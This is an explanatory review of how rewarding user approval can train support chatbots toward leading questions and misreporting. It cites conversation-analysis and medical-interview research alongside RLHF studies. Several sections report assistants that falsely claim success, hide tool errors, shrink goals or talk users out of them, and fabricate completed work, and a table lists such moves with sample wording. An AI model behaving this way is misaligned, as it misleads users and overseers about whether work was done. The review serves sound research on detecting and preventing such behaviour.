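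Their most successful training method also penalised the bot for straying from the word choices of the language model it started as, which kept its sentences plausible. In one conversation, a user opens with "hey, what's up?", and the bot replies that it hopes the user has a great day and sends its best wishes. The user answers, "oh thank you that's very sweet of you." The bot has responded to a greeting with something close to a farewell and been thanked for it, much like Meta's chatbot five years later.

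Eighty paid online workers then talked to the bots and rated them. The two bots trained with the penalty and a mixture of rewards drew more positive reactions than the original language model, with standardised scores of 0.10 and 0.25 against −0.04. But the workers rated them lower for quality, fluency, diversity, relevance and empathy, giving them 12.2 and 11.3 out of 35 in total, against 16.0 for the original.

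The trained bots repeated themselves, and Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small dataset had narrowed what they could say. So the low ratings don't prove that pursuing positive reactions made the bots worse. A second comparison, of eight bots with one reward each, shows the same mismatch between users' reactions and their ratings. The bot rewarded for its own cheerfulness drew the most positive reactions and received the lowest total rating. Each figure comes from only 40 ratings and many of the differences are within the margin of error, so the exact order means little. Even so, users' positive reactions during the chats would have been a poor guide to which bot they preferred.

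Chasing laughter didn't produce a comedian, either. The bots rewarded for it became extremely supportive and cheerful.

### Emotional support as a training goal

It is reasonable to train an emotional-support assistant to cheer people up, because that is a large part of its job, whereas a phone-support assistant that cheers people up without fixing their phones has failed. *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes this goal explicit. It defines emotional support over several turns as a process of eliciting positive emotion and describes a system called SUPPORTER built around that definition.

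The reward used to train SUPPORTER never measured users' emotional reactions to its replies. One part was the positivity of SUPPORTER's reply minus that of the user's messages. Another compared the reply's positivity with that of the user's next message, but that message came from a recorded conversation with a human supporter, so SUPPORTER's reply could not affect it. The rest of the reward was for coherence. Training could therefore only make SUPPORTER's replies more positive and improve their fit with the recorded conversations.

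This kind of score can reward generic replies. One of the rival systems came second on the first measure, and its replies included stock lines such as "I am glad I could help you". Zhou and colleagues criticise those lines as generic but note that they score high on positive emotion. The quoted line also claims that the system helped, without any confirmation from the user.

Zhou and colleagues knew that misplaced cheer can annoy people, and they designed the reward to favor empathy early in a conversation and encouragement later. Three crowdworkers acted out 100 unhappy situations with SUPPORTER and with other systems. They found SUPPORTER more supportive than a standard baseline 59% of the time and less supportive 34% of the time. However, people playing a part may be easier to cheer up than people in distress.

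Some later systems are trained with rewards based on a simulated user's reactions. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) describes an assistant for practical tasks that receives a reward of +1, 0 or −1 depending on the simulated user's next emotion. Wang and colleagues also based rewards on a simulated user's emotions in RLVER.

Other methods score only the supporter's reply, not the user's reaction. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026) rewards each counselling reply for its quality, given the conversation so far. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a growing use of written criteria for this scoring, and argues that the priorities should change as a person's needs move from reassurance to understanding and then to practical advice. A system trained this way can still settle on a comforting phrase that scores well. *PEER*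 (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns that reinforcement learning can amplify repetitive responses in emotional support, and gives redundant replies less weight in training.

Aiming for happier users has a less obvious drawback, which appears in work on Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 things a user might do after a reply, including agreeing, expressing appreciation, complaining and coming back days later. They took 1,500 openings from real conversations and continued each with a simulated user. At every turn, the system generated several candidate replies and kept the one predicted to get the best reactions. The researchers then changed the weights on the 39 predictions to see what each kind of reward would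 favor.

When a system chose replies only to elicit the user's agreement, it achieved 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that it achieved using a broad mixture of signals. Signs of distress became rarer, but users' messages also became shorter. Zhu and colleagues conclude that users were disclosing less, and that the fall in distress did not mean they were better off. When the system instead chose replies to draw long messages from users, they expressed more distress and rumination.

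These users were simulated, and real ones might not go quiet in the same way, but the mechanism is plausible. Someone who gets warm agreement and no questions has less reason to say what is wrong, and a grader that checks the transcript for sadness will find less of it. Slingshot deployed a version trained on a mixture of signals. Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work there, report that this version improved retention and markers of therapeutic progress in a live test.

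### Why a reward for closings can suppress check-ins

Training gave Meta's chatbot no reward for a user's answer, so it gained nothing by asking a question like "All sorted now?" Asking could even reduce its reward by prolonging a conversation that might otherwise have ended with a heart reaction.

Other training signals encourage questions. Jaques and colleagues included a reward of half a point for a question word and half a point for a question mark. One of their bots, trained without the penalty for straying from ordinary language, asked only questions, most of which made no sense.

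A reward for keeping people talking would probably also favor questions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Meta's social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One user signal the team tried was whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. Questions would tend to raise that score even when unnecessary, and goodbyes would tend to lower it. The team ended up using only predictions of continued conversation and of thumbs-up, and only to help select training examples. Their main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, because they found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. The annotators also regularly checked for phrases that recurred across conversations, which should catch a chatbot that keeps repeating the same expressions of love.

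The number of check-ins an assistant makes is a poor measure of whether its training has gone wrong. Giving credit when the user confirms a fix, as Zhao and colleagues' grader does, creates an incentive for the policy to ask for confirmation. If the grader gives credit for hearts instead, the policy may learn to wish the woman in the taxi queue a lovely trip without finding out whether her phone works. A reviewer at Meta who looked only for needless requests for approval would probably have preferred the aggressive version to the baseline, because the aggressive version asked about half as many follow-up questions.

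## How the wording of a question produces a yes

A count of check-ins also doesn't show how the assistant worded them. "All sorted now?" and "Does a web page open, or do you still get an error?" each count as one question. The woman in the taxi queue can answer the first with a polite yes and put her phone away, but she has to look at her phone to answer the second.

### Why a yes is easier to give

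Conversation analysis, the close study of recordings of ordinary talk, offers one explanation for why people agree so readily. In *Opening up Closings*, Schegloff and Sacks describe how people often talk in pairs of turns, such as two greetings, or a question and an answer. Once one person has said the first half of a pair, the other is expected to give the second, and people notice if nothing comes. So when a support chat ends with a question, a user who might otherwise have left without a word is expected to answer.

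*Sobre as preferências por concordância* (2011), a Portuguese translation of a lecture Sacks gave in 1973, describes how speakers build questions to receive a particular kind of answer, the "preferred" one. The term describes the form of the question, whatever the speaker hopes to hear. People give preferred answers briefly and at once, but they delay, preface, soften and explain the others. "All sorted now?" is built to receive a yes, so a no tends to come out as "Well, I did try that, but it's still not really loading, maybe I did something wrong."

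A doctor can hear a patient hesitate before saying yes, but a grader reading "Yes, thanks" can't see the pause unless the transcript has timestamps. A softened answer such as "Sort of, I'll have another go later" may well mean no, but a scheme like Zhao and colleagues' could easily score it as vague rather than as a no.

People sometimes resist the preferred answer. In a consultation quoted in *Agenda Setting in Outpatient Consultation of Older Adults With Long‐COVID*, a doctor greets a patient with "Everything's good?" and she answers "I wish". He has to ask two more questions before her long COVID comes up, and even then she doesn't ask for his help with it.

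### Five leading questions and their neutral versions

An assistant could make the favourable answer easier in at least five ways.

| What makes the answer easy | Leading version | More neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no form | "All sorted now?" | "What happens when you open a web page?" |
| Success taken for granted | "Now that that's fixed, do you need anything else?" | "Did changing the setting bring the data back, or is it still off?" |
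| Options that omit failure | "Is it working perfectly, or just a little slow?" | "Is the data working normally, working slowly or not working at all?" |
| A request after a farewell | "Enjoy your trip! All good, I hope?" | "Before you go, could you load a page and tell me whether it opens?" |
| Social cost of saying no | "I've really tried my best for you today. Are you happy with my help?" | "Is the data back? If not, there's another setting to try." |

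Even a plain yes/no question isn't quite neutral. *One Type of Polar, Information-Seeking Question and Its Stance of Probability* (2020) argues that the positive form of a question such as "Did you go fishing?" carries a stance on how likely the answer is, even without words like "any" that would tilt the answer.

When the assistant asks "Now that that's fixed, do you need anything else?", it assumes the phone works without checking. A user whose phone still has no data, but who needs nothing else, can truthfully type "no", and the transcript will look like a solved case. To correct this, she has to dispute the opening clause instead of answering the question. Answer options that leave out failure create a similar problem. She can always type her own answer, but if the app shows the options as buttons, none of them is accurate.

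A question asked during a farewell can push a user toward saying yes. Schegloff and Sacks point out that turn-taking alone doesn't end a conversation, because every finished turn gives someone else the chance to speak. Falling silent may come across as angry or brusque, so people usually end by exchanging goodbyes. They often use thanks to wind up a conversation too, especially with someone who provides a service, and they tend to answer a good wish with thanks. A user will say "Thanks!" to "Enjoy your trip!" whether or not the phone they asked about works. If the assistant then adds "All good, I hope?", a user who says no has to reopen a conversation that both sides had started to close.

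When an assistant says how hard it has tried, answering no sounds like criticism. If the user answers no to the neutral version in the table, the assistant tries again, so the answer is useful.

### "Something else" and "anything else"

The wording of questions matters to doctors because patients often arrive with a second problem and leave without mentioning it. In *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (2007), John Heritage and colleagues tested two questions with 20 family doctors and 224 patients in Los Angeles County and a Pennsylvania town. Patients listed their concerns on a survey before the visit. The researchers filmed the visits and counted the listed concerns that the doctor never addressed.

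Each doctor first saw four patients in the usual way. The researchers then randomly assigned each doctor to ask either "Is there something else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "anything else" once a patient had presented the main complaint. Compared with the usual visits, "something else" eliminated 78% of unmet concerns, while "anything else" had no statistically significant effect (p = .122). Neither question changed the length of the visit.

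*Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a summary from the US agency that funded the trial, reports that among patients with more than one concern, 90% said yes to "something else" and 53% said yes to "anything else". Heritage's explanation is that "any" subtly conveys that the doctor expects a no. English speakers say "I don't have any pain" but "I have some pain".

These figures show how much one word can change the value of an answer as evidence. Suppose that patients with nothing more to raise always say no. They are then ten times as likely as patients with another concern to say no to "something else" (100% against 10%), but only about twice as likely to say no to "anything else" (100% against 47%).

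The comparison is based on few patients, though. If ten doctors each asked seven patients each question, and about 40% of patients had more than one concern, each percentage covers about 28 patients. A true gap anywhere from about 15 to 60 points would fit the data.

Customer-service agents often finish with "Is there anything else I can help you with?" The reply "No, that's all, thanks" suggests the customer is satisfied, so in this case a no, rather than a yes, makes the assistant look helpful. Nearly half of the patients in Heritage's study who had more than one concern did not say yes to the same kind of question, even though they had written their concerns down shortly before.

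In a later British study, *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns* (Leydon, Stuart and colleagues, 2018), some doctors asked about "any other concerns" and others about "some other concerns". The wording seemed to make no difference to how many concerns patients raised. But this was a feasibility study, with 21 general practitioners and 320 patients, and it reported only descriptive statistics. There was also little room for a better question to help, because only nine of the 252 patients with complete answers left without voicing everything they had planned to discuss. In about half of the consultations where doctors had no special instructions, patients brought up a further issue or mentioned a list without any prompting. "Are there some other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?" is also slightly odd English, which may have weakened the contrast.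 The two studies are compatible if wording matters mainly where many people are holding something back.

Leydon and colleagues suspect that timing matters more than the choice of word. Robinson, Tate and Heritage (2016), in *Agenda-setting revisited*, looked at 407 filmed visits in which nobody had told the doctors what to ask. Of the 22 patients asked about further concerns before the doctor had finished taking their history, 11 raised something, compared with 12 of the 51 asked later. In 25 visits, doctors asked about further concerns or questions a second or third time, and patients raised nothing more in response.

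This was an observational study, so the late questions may have failed partly because patients had already said everything they wanted to. But the pattern is consistent with an invitation to raise a problem being less effective near the end of a visit, and doctors asked roughly 40% of these questions while closing the visit.

The topic of the question also mattered. Doctors sometimes asked whether patients had any questions, which sounds just as open. None of the 58 patients asked this way raised a new medical problem, although almost all of these questions also came late. In a support chat, "Any questions?" likewise invites the user to ask about the instructions, so a user who understood them may say no even though the phone still has no data.

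### Agreeing that everything was fine

Wording can also change what people say about a service they have already received. Many satisfaction surveys ask patients whether they agree with favourable statements. In *Bias in patient satisfaction surveys*, Dunsch, Evans and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,200 patients in Nigeria to hear either favourable or unfavourable statements. The two groups should therefore have been about equally satisfied, but 95% expressed satisfaction when that meant agreeing with a favourable statement, compared with 87% when it meant disagreeing with an unfavourable one.

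In the World Bank's *Pitfalls of Patient Satisfaction Surveys and How to Avoid Them*, David Evans, one of the researchers, reports that satisfaction fell on 10 of the 11 items. The statement "The lab fees were reasonable today" drew agreement from 88% of patients, but only 69% disagreed that the fees were too expensive. (He gives the overall average under unfavourable wording as 88%, a point higher than the published abstract.)

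When the share of satisfied patients drops from 95% to 87%, the share of unhappy patients more than doubles, from 5% to 13%. Neither satisfaction figure is accurate, because people who tend to agree with whatever they hear will also agree that the clinic is dirty. Similarly, an assistant that asked "It's still broken, isn't it?" would lead the user toward saying that the problem remains.

Evans recommends mixing favourable and unfavourable statements, or dropping the agree/disagree format. *Patient Satisfaction Measurement* cites a review that recommends answer options written for the specific question, such as "very clean" to "very dirty" for a question about cleanliness. A question about the phone could likewise offer "working normally", "working slowly" and "not working at all".

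Evans describes another Nigerian survey, in which at least 90% of patients agreed with each of 20 favourable statements. Shortages of drugs, missing equipment and a lack of electricity did not lower these scores. Agreement still carried some information, because patients were slightly more satisfied at clinics whose staff did better at diagnosing hypothetical cases.

### Does any of this apply to a chatbot?

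None of these patients was typing to a machine, and they may have been agreeable partly because of the person in front of them or because they wanted to keep receiving care. *Measurement, determinants and outcomes of maternal care satisfaction in Nigeria*, a systematic review, suggests that mothers may want to please providers, especially since many surveys use an interviewer. *Psychometric and qualitative assessment of the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire-8 (CSQ-8)*, a study of Syrians using mental-health services, notes that people with few services to choose from may hold back criticism for fear of losing access.

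There is evidence against relying too heavily on either of these explanations for high ratings. *Does it matter whether the recipient of patient questionnaires in general practice* describes a randomised trial in which patients returned questionnaires either to their own doctor's practice or to an independent researcher. Satisfaction didn't differ between the two groups, but answers to more detailed questions about behaviour did, which the researchers attribute to patients wanting to look good.

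Evans mentions a study in Paraguay where satisfaction was 40% lower when interviewers asked patients at home a few days after the visit. Patients may have been franker away from the clinic, but by then they also knew more about whether the treatment had worked.

A phone user has less to fear from a chatbot than from a person and can close the window without offending anyone, so the pressure to be polite is probably weaker, but it doesn't seem to vanish. One user thanked Jaques and colleagues' bot for being "very sweet", and people rated Song and colleagues' robot generously. Neither case shows how often people will tell a machine that something works when it doesn't.

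The other effects depend less on politeness. A yes is quicker to type than an explanation, especially on a phone. A question that assumes the fix worked doesn't ask whether it did, and a menu without "not working" doesn't let the user choose that answer. A user has a good reason to say no, since it might bring more help, but many patients in Heritage's study who had a second concern didn't say yes to "anything else", even though they had the same reason to do so.

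### How training could find the wording

In an example with invented figures, an assistant fixes the phone for 60% of its users, and a grader awards 1 for a yes and 0 for anything else. If the assistant asks "Does a web page open now, or not?", 95% of the users it helped say yes, as do 10% of the others, who misread the question or answer carelessly. If it asks "All sorted now?", 95% of the users it helped still say yes, but so do 40% of the others.

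The average reward rises from 0.61 to 0.73. All of the increase comes from people whose phones don't work, because nearly everyone else already said yes to the neutral question. Users with working phones are 9.5 times as likely as the others to say yes to the neutral question, but only 2.4 times as likely to say yes to the other one. Rewarding yeses therefore favours the question that reveals less about whether the user's phone works.

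The gain from leading wording equals the share of users the assistant failed to help multiplied by 0.3, the rise in false yeses. The gain is only 0.03 for an assistant that helps 90% of users, but it is 0.30 on a task where the assistant never succeeds, which is more than it could gain there with any honest question.

Leading questions can arise without anyone designing them. Language models learn from text that includes plenty of customer service talk, so a model might already ask "All sorted?" or "Anything else I can help with?" Training on users' answers only has to make these questions more common. People can also settle on such wording without an algorithm. Before Heritage's trial, textbooks on medical interviewing recommended "anything else", presumably because it sounded like an open invitation.

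None of the training experiments by Zhao, Williams, Han or Jaques and their colleagues shows that rewarding the user's answer teaches a policy to ask leading confirmation questions, so this is still a prediction. Better service could explain the rise in confirmations that Zhao and colleagues saw. Baldo and colleagues found that training favoured either/or closing questions and replies that credited clients with an insight before they had agreed to it, but their reward model scored the counsellor's words, not the client's answer. To demonstrate the effect, researchers would need to reward the answer, check separately whether the help had worked, and see whether the policy moved towards questions that drew more false yeses.

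## Presenting a problem as solved

Even a neutral question is useful only if the user knows the answer. Suppose a phone company's assistant tries to reset a customer's line through an internal tool, the reset fails, and the assistant tells her it worked. When it asks whether the problem is solved, she says yes because she believes it. Better wording won't help, because she doesn't know that her phone still isn't working. It might help with a customer who knows this but says yes out of politeness.

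An assistant has at least four ways to get an honest report of success without having succeeded.

| Move | What the assistant writes after the reset fails | What the user sincerely replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a success that didn't happen | "I've reset your line, and your data will be back in a few minutes." | "Great, that's sorted then." |
| Leaving out the failure | "Your settings are correct and your roaming plan is active." | "Good, thanks for checking." |
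| Shrinking the goal | "You're on the airport Wi-Fi now, so you're back online." | "Yes, I'm online, thanks." |
| Talking the user out of the goal | "Data abroad can be expensive. Do you really need it tonight?" | "I suppose not. I'll leave it." |

The false claim works because the user can't see the tool, so she believes the assistant and repeats its claim. The assistant can also mislead her without saying anything false, by leaving out the failure. Her roaming plan may well be active, but people expect a support agent to mention a failed repair, so she assumes nothing failed.

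When the assistant shrinks the goal, her answer is true of the smaller goal. She is online, and she may not notice the substitution until her taxi leaves the airport and she loses the connection. If the assistant instead talks her out of the goal, she may have no false belief, because she has decided to do without data tonight and has nothing left to complain about. Someone would have to compare the outcome with her first message to see that the assistant never did what she asked.

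### Rating work that the user can only partly see

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy against a reward model fitted to people's preferences. Earlier theory assumed these people could see everything that happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when they can't. In their model, a person sees part of the events, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the work by its expected value under that belief. Training then favours the policy whose work looks best to that person, even if another policy does better work.

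Lang and colleagues measure the gap in both directions:

overestimation error = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimation error = max(0, true value − apparent value)

Lang and colleagues then compare the trained policy with the truly best policy. Deceptive inflation means the trained policy has a higher average overestimation error than the best one and also looks better. Overjustification means it has a lower average underestimation error but does less good. In the second case, the person ends up better informed, but the gain isn't worth what is lost. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

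The phone company's reset tool can produce both problems. In an invented example, the reset works half the time. A successful reset is worth 10 points to the user, a failure the assistant reports is worth 0, and a failure it hides is worth −2. The hidden failure is worse because she waits for her data instead of looking for another way to get online. She rates the chat before the data has had time to return. If the assistant writes only "I've run the reset", she thinks there is an 80% chance it worked, so she values the chat at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 points. After a successful reset, the assistant can also take her through the network logs line by line, which removes all doubt but wastes time worth 1 point to her.

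| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Reports failures, keeps successes brief | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Hides failures, keeps successes brief | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| Reports failures, proves successes | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Hides failures, proves successes | 3.5 | 8.3 |

Hiding failures is deceptive inflation, and walking her through the logs is overjustification. Training on her ratings would favour the policy that does both, even though it is the worst of the four, because it looks best to her.

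Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the policy that looks best differs from the policy that is best, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

How much an assistant gains by hiding a failure depends on how suspicious the user is. In the phone example, hiding a failure looks better than reporting it unless the user thinks the chance of success is below one in six. Lang and colleagues calculated a similar threshold for an assistant that installs software and can send error messages where the user won't see them. In their simulations, the trained assistant stopped hiding errors exactly at the predicted threshold. If users knew the assistant's policy precisely and reasoned perfectly, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic, apparent and true value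 would match on average, just as the calibrated grader's average matches the true rate of help.

Their analysis covers hidden errors better than it covers lies. It assumes that what people see depends on the state of the world and not directly on what the assistant does, so it leaves out cases where the assistant simply announces a result. They mention an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing. Such announcements probably make the problem worse, since an assistant can easily write "it worked", but the theorem doesn't cover them.

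### A booking assistant that learned to hide errors

Williams and colleagues tested this with an assistant that could say anything about the result. They used another language model to write 12,800 opening scenes across four kinds of booking task. In a typical scene, a user asks for a ticket and supplies the details. The assistant then calls a booking tool, which returns an error, such as a server outage. The user can't see the call or the error.

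The assistant, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, then had to write the next message. Another copy of the same model played the user, and the conversation lasted two turns. The simulated user tended to give a bad rating when the assistant mentioned an error. The template for the error message also included an instruction not to suggest certain actions afterwards, which may have left the assistant fewer honest ways to be useful.

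In each round of training, Williams and colleagues added up the ratings in each conversation and trained the assistant on only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The assistant learned to do three things:

- tell the user that the booking had succeeded
- question whether the user should book at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather
- carry on as if it had never called the tool, for instance by asking for more details

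The AI presented problems as solved by falsely claiming success, talking the user out of the goal, or leaving out the failure. All three avoided the bad rating that came with mentioning the error.

When a second model, GPT-4o-mini, filtered the training data, the chatbot learned to discourage users from travelling instead of falsely confirming their bookings. The filter may have missed this because a question about the weather, unlike a false confirmation, doesn't contradict the tool's error message. Users would probably discover the lie eventually, as Williams and colleagues point out, but a traveller who has decided to stay at home may never find out that the booking tool was broken.

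In the therapy-style chat experiment where only 2% of users were susceptible, the model had to identify which users to target. The booking assistant didn't have to, because no user could see the error.

The simulated user was designed to dislike error messages, so the experiment shows what a policy learns from such ratings but does not measure how often real travellers would give them. Some people would rate an assistant lower for reporting a server failure, while others would appreciate knowing. Problem behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but those are small by current standards. In exploratory work, Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was too unstable to produce much more harm than with one or two turns.

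### Human evaluators and convincing wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged the output of two language models. One small model learned to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another learned to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten computing students had ten minutes to judge each program.

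Training barely changed how often the models were right, but the share of their work that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. Evaluators also accepted more of the wrong answers about stories. The share they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

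The story model learned to invent more convincing evidence. The programming model learned to write faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators thought to run. This was close to shrinking the goal, because the training reward checked only the two easiest tests for each problem and the model met that smaller target. An evaluator who saw all the tests pass could sincerely report that the program worked.

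Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked the code and disputed what the experiment shows about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so it could only reward arguments for sounding good, and the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly.

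Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three set-ups, using the full story, a newer model and some other changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the other two set-ups. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and Carroll is one of the researchers behind the booking experiment.

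Wen and colleagues' evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the size of that effect doesn't reliably indicate what happens when a reward model has the relevant information. The dispute also fits Lang and colleagues' theory. A reward model that judges answers about a story it hasn't seen is an extreme case of a grader with a partial view, and giving it the story allowed it to reward accuracy.

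### False completion claims by more recent assistants

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how often assistants overstate what they have done. They test already-trained models, so they can show how common the behaviour is but not which reward produced it.

The study closest to a support chat is Advani (2026), *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, which analyses 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Advani looked for conversations in which the agent said in its last message that it had completed an action, but the company's database showed that the task had failed. In airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, these false successes made up 45% and 48% of failures, or about one in ten of all conversations. Across models, the share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a version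 of Qwen3.

The telecom tasks included fixing faults on a user's device, and the simulated user could check the result. False successes fell to 3% of failures, or 15 conversations out of 4,050. Advani warns that this is only one type of task and that something else about it could explain the difference. But the drop is what one would expect if assistants mostly overclaim when users can't check the result. The woman in the taxi queue can at least try loading a web page, while a customer waiting for a refund has to trust the agent.

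Models may be fairly honest when a tool clearly reports an error. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up facts, such as an account balance, with a tool that always failed. When the tool returned an error status, none of the model's answers were dishonest under a typical set of instructions. When the tool reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of its answers were dishonest. Sethi and colleagues counted an answer as dishonest if the model invented a value, passed on an unusable one as the answer, or blamed a rule that didn't exist. Some of these answers may therefore be misreadings of the tool's output.

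The booking tool in Williams and colleagues' experiment did report its errors, and their assistant also almost always behaved acceptably before training. Together, the two results suggest that a model can learn from ratings to lie about a clear error even if it wouldn't normally do so. The comparison is loose, because the models differ and looking up a balance isn't the same as making a booking. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gives less reason to expect honesty without such training. It tested 11 agents on 200 tasks with obstacles in the way and found that agents hid failures. In one example, an agent that couldn't download a file made up its contents, saved the fake and reported success.

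An assistant can also overclaim when the only obstacle is tedious work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review collections of files and describe what they had covered. Every collection was small enough for the models to read in full. Smyth and colleagues then checked the record of each agent's actions, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file.

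In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In those runs, it claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time, said nothing about the untouched files 27.5% of the time, and acknowledged them about 20% of the time.

Models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but it falsely claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete runs. Grok 4.6 made that claim in only about 10% of its incomplete runs, but did not mention the gap in 66%. A reviewer who checked only for false statements would have greatly overestimated Grok's honesty.

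Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that had looked at every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew that the rest still had to be checked. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to strain the agents' thoroughness, so these rates don't apply to everyday use.

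People also encounter this problem outside tests. In users' accounts of working with agents, *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 679 cases, or 10.3%, in which an agent reported doing something it hadn't done. One user discovered only later that an agent had failed to update one of 15 files. Such counts leave out cases in which the user still believes the agent.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that this happens because graders often can't tell finished work from a convincing account of it, but they didn't test this explanation. They cite OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. This evidence comes from a commercial model, but it rests on the developer's own account.

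### When reassurance is real help

An explanation is enough to solve some problems. A traveller notices an "R" beside the signal bars and worries that her phone is broken. The assistant tells her that the R stands for roaming and that the phone is working normally, and she replies "Oh good, thanks". Her only problem was a mistaken worry, so the explanation solved it, and a grader should give the assistant credit.

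Whether words alone can help depends on what the user wanted. Believing she has a working data connection or a plane ticket doesn't give her one, so a cheerful description of a failed reset changes only what she reports. If she wanted to understand something, make a decision or stop worrying, words can be enough. Even false reassurance may help her for a few minutes by making her calmer in the taxi queue, but her data still won't come back, and she will have lost time she could have used to find another way to get online.

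A useful test is whether the user would still call the problem solved if she had all the information the assistant has. The traveller with the "R" would, but the woman whose assistant hid the failed reset would not.

The same test distinguishes a fair compromise from a goal that the assistant has reduced without telling the user. Suppose the assistant writes, "The reset failed and I can't fix it tonight, but the airport Wi-Fi is free and our shop opens at nine." If she answers "That'll do", she has knowingly settled for less, and a grader could reasonably count that as partial help.

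Advice against the goal is harder to judge because it may be good advice. A traveller about to fly into a snowstorm might be glad of a warning. But the storm is just as bad whether or not the booking tool works, so an assistant giving honest advice should mention it equally often in both cases. Researchers could run the same requests with a working tool and a broken one. If the doubts about New York's weather appeared mainly when the tool was broken, they would be a way of avoiding a bad rating. Williams and colleagues' booking scenes all involved a tool error, so their experiment doesn't include that comparison.

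## Simulated users and language-model judges as sources of approval

In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, a language model played the travellers, who disliked hearing about errors. Many of the training methods in earlier sections also have a language model write the user's messages, because people are too slow and expensive for all the conversations that training needs. The policy then learns what makes that model express satisfaction, which may not be what satisfies a person.

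A simulated user is probably also easier to steer. Real people differ in mood and patience, so a closing line that draws thanks from one person may not work on the next, and the policy needs many conversations to learn the line's average effect. A simulated user's persona may change between conversations, but the same weights produce every answer. If "All sorted now?" gets a yes once, it will probably get one again, so training can reinforce the question early.

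### Politer, more patient and slower to leave

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with people on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service test that checks the company's database at the end. They had 451 people recruited online and 31 language models play customers, all dealing with the same agent. The table compares people with one widely used simulator, GPT-4o.

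| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

These counts are approximate because they rely on word lists and text patterns. But they fit the examples, in which a person tells the agent "This is ridiculous" while a simulated customer tries another approach and offers an email address. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Phan and colleagues report a wider gap, with 82.4% to 84.4% for three commercial simulators. Their figure for people is also 63.6%, although they name a newer agent, so their figures for people and simulators may come from different agents.

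Newer models aren't much closer to people than GPT-4o. On Zhou and colleagues' index of resemblance, which runs from 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored 71.2, GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 and the best simulator scored 76.0. Comparing one group of people with another gave 92.7. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested simulated conversations with three detectors trained to tell human from machine text. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the best of the ordinary assistants they prompted to act as users, at least one detector classified its text as human in only 10.2% of conversations.

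It is harder to say how much more readily simulated users give thanks than real users do. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite language, such as "please", "thank you" and apologies, in 39.2% of simulated users' messages and 19.9% of people's, but it didn't count thanks separately. Real users rarely praise chatbots. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label about 239,000 follow-up messages that people had sent to ChatGPT. The model labelled 1.26% as praise and 14.15% as criticism. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that when people say thank you, they typically do so in their last message.

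A policy gains the most from asking for thanks when the simulated user gives them only when asked. If the user were so polite that it thanked the assistant in every conversation, all the rollouts would score the same on thanks, and the policy would gain nothing by asking.

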